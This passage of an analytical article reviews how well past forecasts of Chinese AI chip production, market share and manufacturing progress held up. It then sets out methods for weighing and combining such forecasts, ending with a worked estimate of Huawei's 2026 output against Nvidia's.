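Their limit of 1 million chips is harder to judge. Epoch AI's figures for 950PRs and for 950DTs with Chinese HBM add up to 990,000, just under the limit, but three-quarters of those are a kind of chip that the forecast didn't include. If the old stockpile doesn't count as "more" foreign HBM, chips that use it also count toward the limit. The total is then about 1.27 million, and the forecast was wrong.

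Patel and colleagues also wrongly predicted that Beijing would stop discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, though they allowed that Beijing's stance might be a bargaining tactic. More than a year later, Beijing was still keeping most of the H200s out.

The White House's figure of a "few million" 910Cs, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted from a press report, was too high. If "a few" means three, the figure is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate of how many 910Cs Huawei will make. Even allowing for the difference between capacity and output, the administration had within six months given one number about four times too low and another several times too high.

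### Three different outcomes for one forecast

Market shares are harder to check than chip counts because research firms measure the market differently. In June 2025, TrendForce predicted that imported chips would make up about 42 percent of China's AI server market that year, down from 63 percent in 2024.

| Source | Foreign share of China's market in 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, via Deng | 34% | AI server market |
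| Bernstein, via ServerNews | about 42% | Value of AI chips |
| IDC, via Khaleej Times | 59% | Number of AI chips |

TrendForce's forecast for imports was too high according to its own later figure, which Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. It was much too low according to IDC's figure, but exactly right according to Bernstein's estimates of 40 percent for Nvidia and 2 percent for AMD, which ServerNews reported.

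In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to have about half of the market in 2026. It raised that forecast to 79 percent by June 2026 and nearly 90 percent by August, according to Tom's Hardware. The total revision was about five times its error for 2025, by its own measure. Much of the change probably reflects policy, since Nvidia's H200s were not arriving in China.

TrendForce's 90 percent can't be right on IDC's measure, because Nvidia's 678,000 chips from the first half of 2026 would alone be 14 percent of the 4.8 million that IDC expects for the year. Perhaps TrendForce leaves out some of the weaker Nvidia chips that IDC counts, or chips that reached China unofficially.

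TrendForce and IDC also disagree about past numbers. According to Zhang, TrendForce's forecast of 5 million high-end Chinese AI chips in 2026 is 83 percent above the previous year. That implies about 2.7 million in 2025, but IDC counted only 1.65 million from all Chinese suppliers. TrendForce's forecast could therefore turn out to be correct by its own count but look far too high by IDC's.

IDC's count for Huawei is probably the best available, because it is close to estimates that other firms reached by studying the supply chain. But it measures shipments rather than production, and IDC hasn't published its method. Its near-exact match with Patel and colleagues' 805,000 is partly luck, since a company rarely ships exactly what it makes in a year. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that even Huawei admits data on Nvidia's share of the Chinese market are hard to collect.

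### The 70 percent target

China's best-known chip target comes from Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan that called for the country to supply 40 percent of its core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Analysts widely applied these numbers to chips.

In January 2021 the market research firm IC Insights predicted that China would miss the target by a wide margin. It calculated that chips made in China were worth 15.9 percent of the Chinese chip market in 2020 and expected that share to reach 19.4 percent in 2025. This was a generous measure of self-sufficiency because it included chips made in China by foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese-owned companies supplied only 5.9 percent of the market in 2020.

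IC Insights correctly predicted that China would miss its 70 percent target, but it underestimated how fast the ratio would grow. TechInsights, which continued the series, put the ratio at about 23 percent for 2023, already above the level IC Insights had forecast for 2025.

By another measure, China roughly reached the target. Goldman's ratio by number of chips was about 70 percent in June 2026, although its ratio for wafers at 7 nm and below was only 8 percent in 2025. The plan didn't specify which measure to use, so Goldman's figures could support a claim that China had met the target or that it had missed it.

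### SMIC's 7 nm chip

In October 2022, the United States imposed export controls to keep China from making advanced processors at about 14 nm and below. In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington.

Forecasters had a warning in July 2022, when TechInsights found a 7 nm chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine. It was reasonable to doubt that SMIC could make a phone processor the same way, because mining chips are small and simple, but not to rule it out, because TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018.

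After the phone came out, doubts shifted from whether SMIC could make such chips to how many it could make. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the US had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Even Nikkei's relatively low figure for early 2026, under 20,000 wafers a month, is enough for tens of millions of phone processors a year.

Some forecasters then expected too much. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC aimed to make 5 nm chips for Huawei as soon as that year. Huawei's next flagship phone, the Mate 70, came out in November 2024 with another 7 nm chip. SMIC's N+3 process, which still falls short of commercial 5 nm, didn't appear in a phone until late 2025.

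### Patterns of error

Most of the forecasts that were too low left out a way Huawei or SMIC got around a restriction, such as using TSMC's dies, stockpiled HBM, slower memory or repeated exposures with DUV machines. Forecasters knew about these workarounds, which were already public in nearly every case, but underestimated how much they would matter. CSIS had described the stockpile before Kessler testified, TechInsights had found SMIC's 7 nm chip a year before the Mate 60 Pro, and Patel and colleagues discussed slower memory but dismissed it.

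Forecasts that were too high usually treated a target or a theoretical capacity as if it were output. Examples include the 70 percent goal, the 5 nm chips expected in 2024, the White House's "few million", and an August 2025 report that China would triple its AI chip output in 2026. Gulf News' sources called the tripling target unrealistic at the time, and they seem to have been right. Huawei's shipments rose by no more than 90 percent year on year in the first half of 2026, and TrendForce expects growth of 83 percent for all Chinese suppliers.

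Yield targets may belong in the same group. In February 2025, the Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at nearly 40 percent, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. More than a year later, Morgan Stanley assumed a yield of 30 percent for the 950PR. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer chip uses a harder process, but each move to a new process can undo some of the progress made on the old one.

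Huawei's production plans are an exception to the rule that targets slip. Its 2025 shipments were about double the plan reported that February, and its 2026 shipments will almost certainly exceed the 700,000 chips in Bloomberg's report. The sources may have known about only some of Huawei's products, and Huawei may also plan cautiously because it can't be sure of getting foreign parts. So far, leaked production plans for certain models have worked better as a minimum for Huawei's total shipments than as a forecast of them.

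Forecasters have also underestimated how fast CXMT would expand. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to produce 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. Nine months later, SemiAnalysis expected 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. The 2026 figures may differ partly because one is an average and the other is for the end of the year, but the newer forecast also has CXMT reaching roughly 500,000 about two years earlier. CXMT's progress in HBM stayed slow over the same period. Chinese firms seem to find it easier to expand production of an ordinary product than to master a difficult new one.

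These conclusions rest on about five cases: two years of Huawei's output, one series of market shares and two older episodes. The cases aren't independent, because Huawei and SMIC appear in most of them and the same stockpiles affected both years of Huawei's output. People also remember the forecasts that failed most dramatically. Five cases are too few to calculate how much to adjust a new forecast. They are also a poor guide to how much stockpiles can help Huawei in future, because it can't use its TSMC dies in the Ascend 950 and has little foreign HBM left from 2024.

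## Weighing and combining the forecasts

Even without a formula for correcting forecasts, a reader can avoid the commonest mistakes by taking each one through the same steps:

1. Restate it in common units: finished chips or H100-equivalents, for a stated year.
2. Write down which policies it assumes.
3. Trace each important number to whoever first estimated it.
4. Ask what the forecaster can see that others can't, and which answer would suit them.
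5. Compare their earlier forecasts of the same quantity with what happened.
6. Combine what is left, with one vote for each original source rather than each report.

Differences in units between forecasts are usually easier to reconcile than differences in wording. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that this term fits ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's prediction could come true more than a decade before any Chinese factory benefits. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocks descriptions of SMIC's N+3 process as a "significant advancement" when SMIC had gone from four years behind to six. SMIC can have advanced significantly and still fallen further behind, because TSMC improved faster.

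### Separating the forecast from the policy

Patel and colleagues' figure of 250,000 to 300,000 chips was conditional on the HBM controls holding, so that Huawei got no more foreign HBM. It was not a forecast of whether the controls would hold.

Many of the best-known numbers are conditional in this way. IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 with no chip exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. CFR calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. None of these conditions held, because smuggling continued and most of the H200s that Washington licensed never reached the mainland. We therefore can't use the 2026 outcome to check whether the estimates were right.

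To turn conditional forecasts into a prediction, a forecaster has to give each policy a probability:

expected output = Σ (probability of the policy) × (output under that policy)

Forecasters have to average quantities of computing power, because averaging the ratios gives a different answer. Suppose the United States would have 30 times China's computing power without exports and 3 times with them, and each policy is equally likely. The average of the two ratios is 16.5. But if American computing power is 100 in both cases, China's is either 3.3 or 33.3, which averages 18.3, and 100 ÷ 18.3 is 5.5. Separate forecasts are more useful for planning for either policy, since neither 16.5 nor 5.5 is the expected ratio under either one.

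Predicting policy is a different skill from estimating yields, and much of it is about timing. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) asked in September whether the listing would happen by 14 October. It happened that December. A forecaster who correctly predicted the listing could still have lost points for expecting it two months too early.

### Five reports, one dataset

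Averaging forecasts works because their errors partly cancel out. If the forecasts share a source, they also share its errors, which don't cancel. For *n* forecasts that are equally accurate, the effect is:

typical error of the average = typical error of one forecast × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two forecasts' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose five reports estimate how much HBM CXMT will make, each with a typical error of 40 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 18 percent. If all five start from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures and ρ is 0.8, the average has a typical error of 37 percent. Averaging a hundred such reports would only reduce that to 36 percent.

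Shared sources are often hard to spot. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Gulf News and RCR Wireless all give the figures of 600,000 chips and 1.6 million dies, but all three repeat one Bloomberg story based on unnamed people, so they count as one source. Epoch AI's stockpile estimate likewise starts from SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million HBM stacks, and an error in that figure would carry over to any estimate based on it.

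A good second source uses different data from the first. IDC counts chips as they ship, so a mistake about CXMT's yields shouldn't affect its figures. IDC may make other mistakes, such as missing chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Agreement between a shipment count and a model of memory supply is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two memory models.

### Discounting an interested source

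Since nearly everyone with good access to information also has a stake in the outcome, ignoring interested sources would leave very little. It is better to ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Huawei can make more than 2 million chips a year, and officials who want to approve a sale then say that it can. If they would say so 80 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, the reader should move from 20 percent to 25. If the claim came instead from someone it hurts, who would make it 30 percent of the time when it was true and 3 percent when it was false, the reader should move from 20 percent to 71. These probabilities are invented, but writing them down makes the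 reader state how much a source's motive matters.

It also helps to consider in which direction a forecaster's interests would bias a forecast. SemiAnalysis has less at stake than Nvidia or the White House, but Patel and colleagues did argue for keeping foreign HBM out of China and putting CXMT on the Entity List. Someone with that aim would want to show very low output without HBM and very high output with it. Patel and colleagues forecast 2026 output of 300,000 without it and more than 5 million with it. An analyst with no such aim would find the same pattern if HBM were the bottleneck, and there is good evidence that it was. Still, the lower forecast needs the closest checking, and it did leave out the slower memory that Huawei later used.

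### Averages, medians and extremising

Research has repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat, even with weights based on past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because estimating good weights takes many past outcomes, and with only a few, the weights mostly reflect luck.

Two years of results can't justify precise weights for the forecasts. Patel and colleagues' estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was within 1 percent of IDC's count, but their forecast of fewer than a million chips in 2026 is almost certainly too low. Past results are still useful for spotting forecasters' habits, such as treating capacity as output.

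A median protects against a single extreme forecast. The median of 300,000, 1.5 million and 3 million is 1.5 million, and the average is 1.6 million. If "a few million" meant 5 million rather than 3 million, the average would rise to 2.3 million and the median would not change. But a median does not protect against copying. If two more reports repeated the 300,000 figure, the median of the five would be 300,000.

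Extremising means pushing a group's average probability further from 50 percent. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence in the 2010s, made its forecasts more accurate this way. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and each reaches 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, after finding different evidence. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84 percent. If both people had read the same report, the combined forecast would still be 70 percent.

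People who forecast Chinese chip production mostly read the same few reports, so there is little case for extremising their combined forecast (moving it closer to 0% or 100%). Too few questions have resolved to show how far to move it.

### What the forecasting sites show

The largest set of public questions is Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament of 27 questions that runs until 2033. Metaculus set it up to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and it has no prize money. Manifold, where people bet play money, and the now-closed RAND Forecasting Initiative have also hosted questions about Chinese chips.

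| Question | Site | Crowd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Chinese firm place a large order for AI chips from the US or its allies before 2027? | Metaculus | 50% | Yes |
| Will a Chinese firm have trained a frontier model on US cloud computing before 2025? | Metaculus | 15% | No |
| Will a Chinese factory exceed 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027? | Metaculus | 79% in 2025 | Open until 1 January 2027 |
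| Will a Chinese factory reach volume production at 3 nm or below before 2030? | Metaculus | 90% | Open |
| Will a Chinese factory use EUV in volume production before 2033? | Metaculus | 87% | Open |

The two resolved questions provide little evidence about the crowd's skill. The crowd did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent on the question about the order for foreign chips, and clearly better on the one about cloud computing.

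Some questions are hard to settle even after the deadline. Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100* was to resolve as yes if a Chinese company officially announced such a chip by the end of 2025. On 20 December its creator planned to resolve it as yes, citing an April Reuters report that the 910C matched the H100. Four days later, after asking Google's Gemini chatbot and reading CFR's analysis, the creator resolved it as no. One trader objected that the question was about an announcement rather than actual performance. CFR says that the 910C comes close to the H100 on paper but performs worse in practice, so both answers were defensible. The result also isn't independent of the forecasts, since CFR's helped to decide it. A later Manifold market avoids part of this problem because its rules don't count a vendor's claims without outside tests.

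The transistor density question could go the same way in January, because the answer may depend on whose measurement the site accepts. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 2025 phone chip well below the threshold, while Huawei puts it just above.

Another question is whether a Chinese firm will order more than 20,000 AI chips designed and made in China before 2027, according to a credible report. Manifold's *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* copies it from Metaculus and gives a 95 percent chance. An order for 910Cs might not count, because many contain dies from TSMC. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would qualify much more clearly once an order is reported. Metaculus annulled a question by Lawrence (2023) about exports of controlled chips to China.

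On manufacturing technology, the Metaculus crowd is far more optimistic about China than most specialists. Epoch AI expects nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent from SMIC this decade, yet the crowd gives 3 nm a 90 percent chance. Squaring the odds to extremise that forecast would raise it to 99 percent. For EUV, AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate that China would reach large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044. It lists reasons why China could be faster, including ASML's former engineers and help from AI, so these dates are only a starting point. Even so, the crowd's 87 percent by 2033 looks too high. Some forecasters may also be allowing for a relaxation of the export controls, since the question's title refers only to a Chinese factory *using* EUV.

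RAND tested whether experts do better than a crowd. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether, before 2026, China would have a machine past the prototype stage that could process 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest. The crowd's final forecast was 37 percent. James reports that China planned to make only about five immersion DUV machines in 2026, so the answer is probably no. A companion question asked about EUV machines by 2030. RAND scored neither question because the people who wanted the forecasts cared about a longer period.

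RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the crowd with a Delphi group, in which experts discuss the question in a workshop. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). Only the 2026 deadline had passed by then, so this is hardly evidence that one method is better.

Slow and unclear results are normal for this kind of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions in an earlier AI tournament had resolved unambiguously after about four years, though some of the others weren't due yet.

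### A worked example for 2026

Three forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 are 300,000 chips (the top of Patel and colleagues' range), 1.5 million (Epoch AI) and 3 million (one reading of the White House's "a few million"). The lowest and highest are for the 910C, which equals 0.76 of an H100. Epoch AI's forecast is for a mix of chips that averages 0.59 of an H100. Epoch AI's median for Nvidia is 23 million H100-equivalents.

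The last two columns change three other assumptions at once, using illustrative ranges. In the column least favourable to Huawei, packaging yield is 70 percent instead of 80, Huawei's chips perform 20 percent worse than their specifications suggest, and Nvidia makes 28 million H100-equivalents. In the column most favourable to Huawei, packaging yield is 90 percent, its chips perform 20 percent better than their specifications suggest, and Nvidia makes 18 million.

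| Huawei's chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output | Least favourable | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 228,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| 3 million | 2.28 million | 9.9% | 5.7% | 17% |

Even in the case most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia makes nearly six times as much computing power. No plausible assumption about yields or software changes that conclusion.

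The number of chips matters much more when Huawei's output is measured in absolute terms rather than against Nvidia's. CFR describes the largest data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, as equivalent to about 275,000 H200s. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 300,000 Huawei chips would fall short of one Colossus, 1.5 million would equal about three and 3 million about eight. A government worried about whether China can equip one or two leading laboratories needs to know which of these figures is right, even though Huawei is far behind Nvidia in all three cases.

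The three counts are no longer equally plausible. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year, which rules out 300,000 as the full-year total. Reaching 3 million would take more than 2.4 million in the second half, over four times as many as in the first. The 300,000 figure is still useful as an estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM alone could support.

That leaves two sources, which get equal weight. Extending IDC's count to December gives between 1.14 million and 1.5 million chips, with a midpoint of about 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal's matching figure isn't counted separately because it came from Huawei's plans. The average is 1.4 million chips. At 0.59 H100s per chip, that equals about 820,000 H100s, or 3.6 percent of Nvidia's output.

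Packaging yield no longer matters much, because IDC counts finished chips. If the true number of chips is between 1.1 million and 1.7 million, and the earlier ranges for performance and Nvidia's output hold, Huawei's share could be from 1.8 to 6.7 percent. Reaching either end would take three errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.5 to 5 percent is more reasonable.

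This estimate needs few assumptions about policy because the year is nearly over. A forecast for 2027 should have at least two versions, one with continued supplies of foreign HBM and one without.

### What should change the estimate

New evidence should move an estimate most when one forecast made it likely and another made it unlikely. These observations would be especially informative:

| Observation | What it would change |
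|---|---|
| IDC's count for all of 2026 | Every 100,000 chips above or below 1.4 million moves Huawei's share by about a quarter of a percentage point |
| A teardown showing who made the 950DT's memory | How much Huawei could make without foreign HBM |
| CXMT's accounts, if they report HBM separately | HBM forecasts for 2027 and 2028 |
| A leading model trained from scratch on Ascends | The discount for software and reliability |
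| Nvidia's results for the year to January 2027 | The 23 million in the denominator |

If a teardown showed that the memory in the 950DT was Korean, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would stay the same. But its estimated output without foreign memory would fall from 2.2 percent of Nvidia's to about 1.6 percent, all of it from the 950PR, and forecasts that rely on CXMT's progress would look much weaker.

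CXMT's accounts may become easier to check. SemiAnalysis reported that the company was going to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and listed companies have to publish regular results. If HBM were still around 1 percent of revenue at the end of 2027, it would be hard to believe that CXMT was using 55,000 wafers a month for it.

Metaculus forecasters increasingly expect a Chinese frontier model trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, if a Chinese firm trains a frontier model at all. They put the chance at 54 percent in 2024 and 80 percent by November 2025. To learn much from such a model, analysts would need to know how many Huawei Ascend chips the developer used, for how long, and how often they failed. The model would matter most if the developer had done the main training run on Ascends, since adjusting a model first trained on Nvidia chips is much less demanding. Even then, the estimate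 of how many chips Huawei makes shouldn't change.

A new rule or a smuggling arrest should mainly change the probability of a policy condition, not the forecast under that condition. Another article that repeats the 1.5 million figure shouldn't change either unless its author has a new source.
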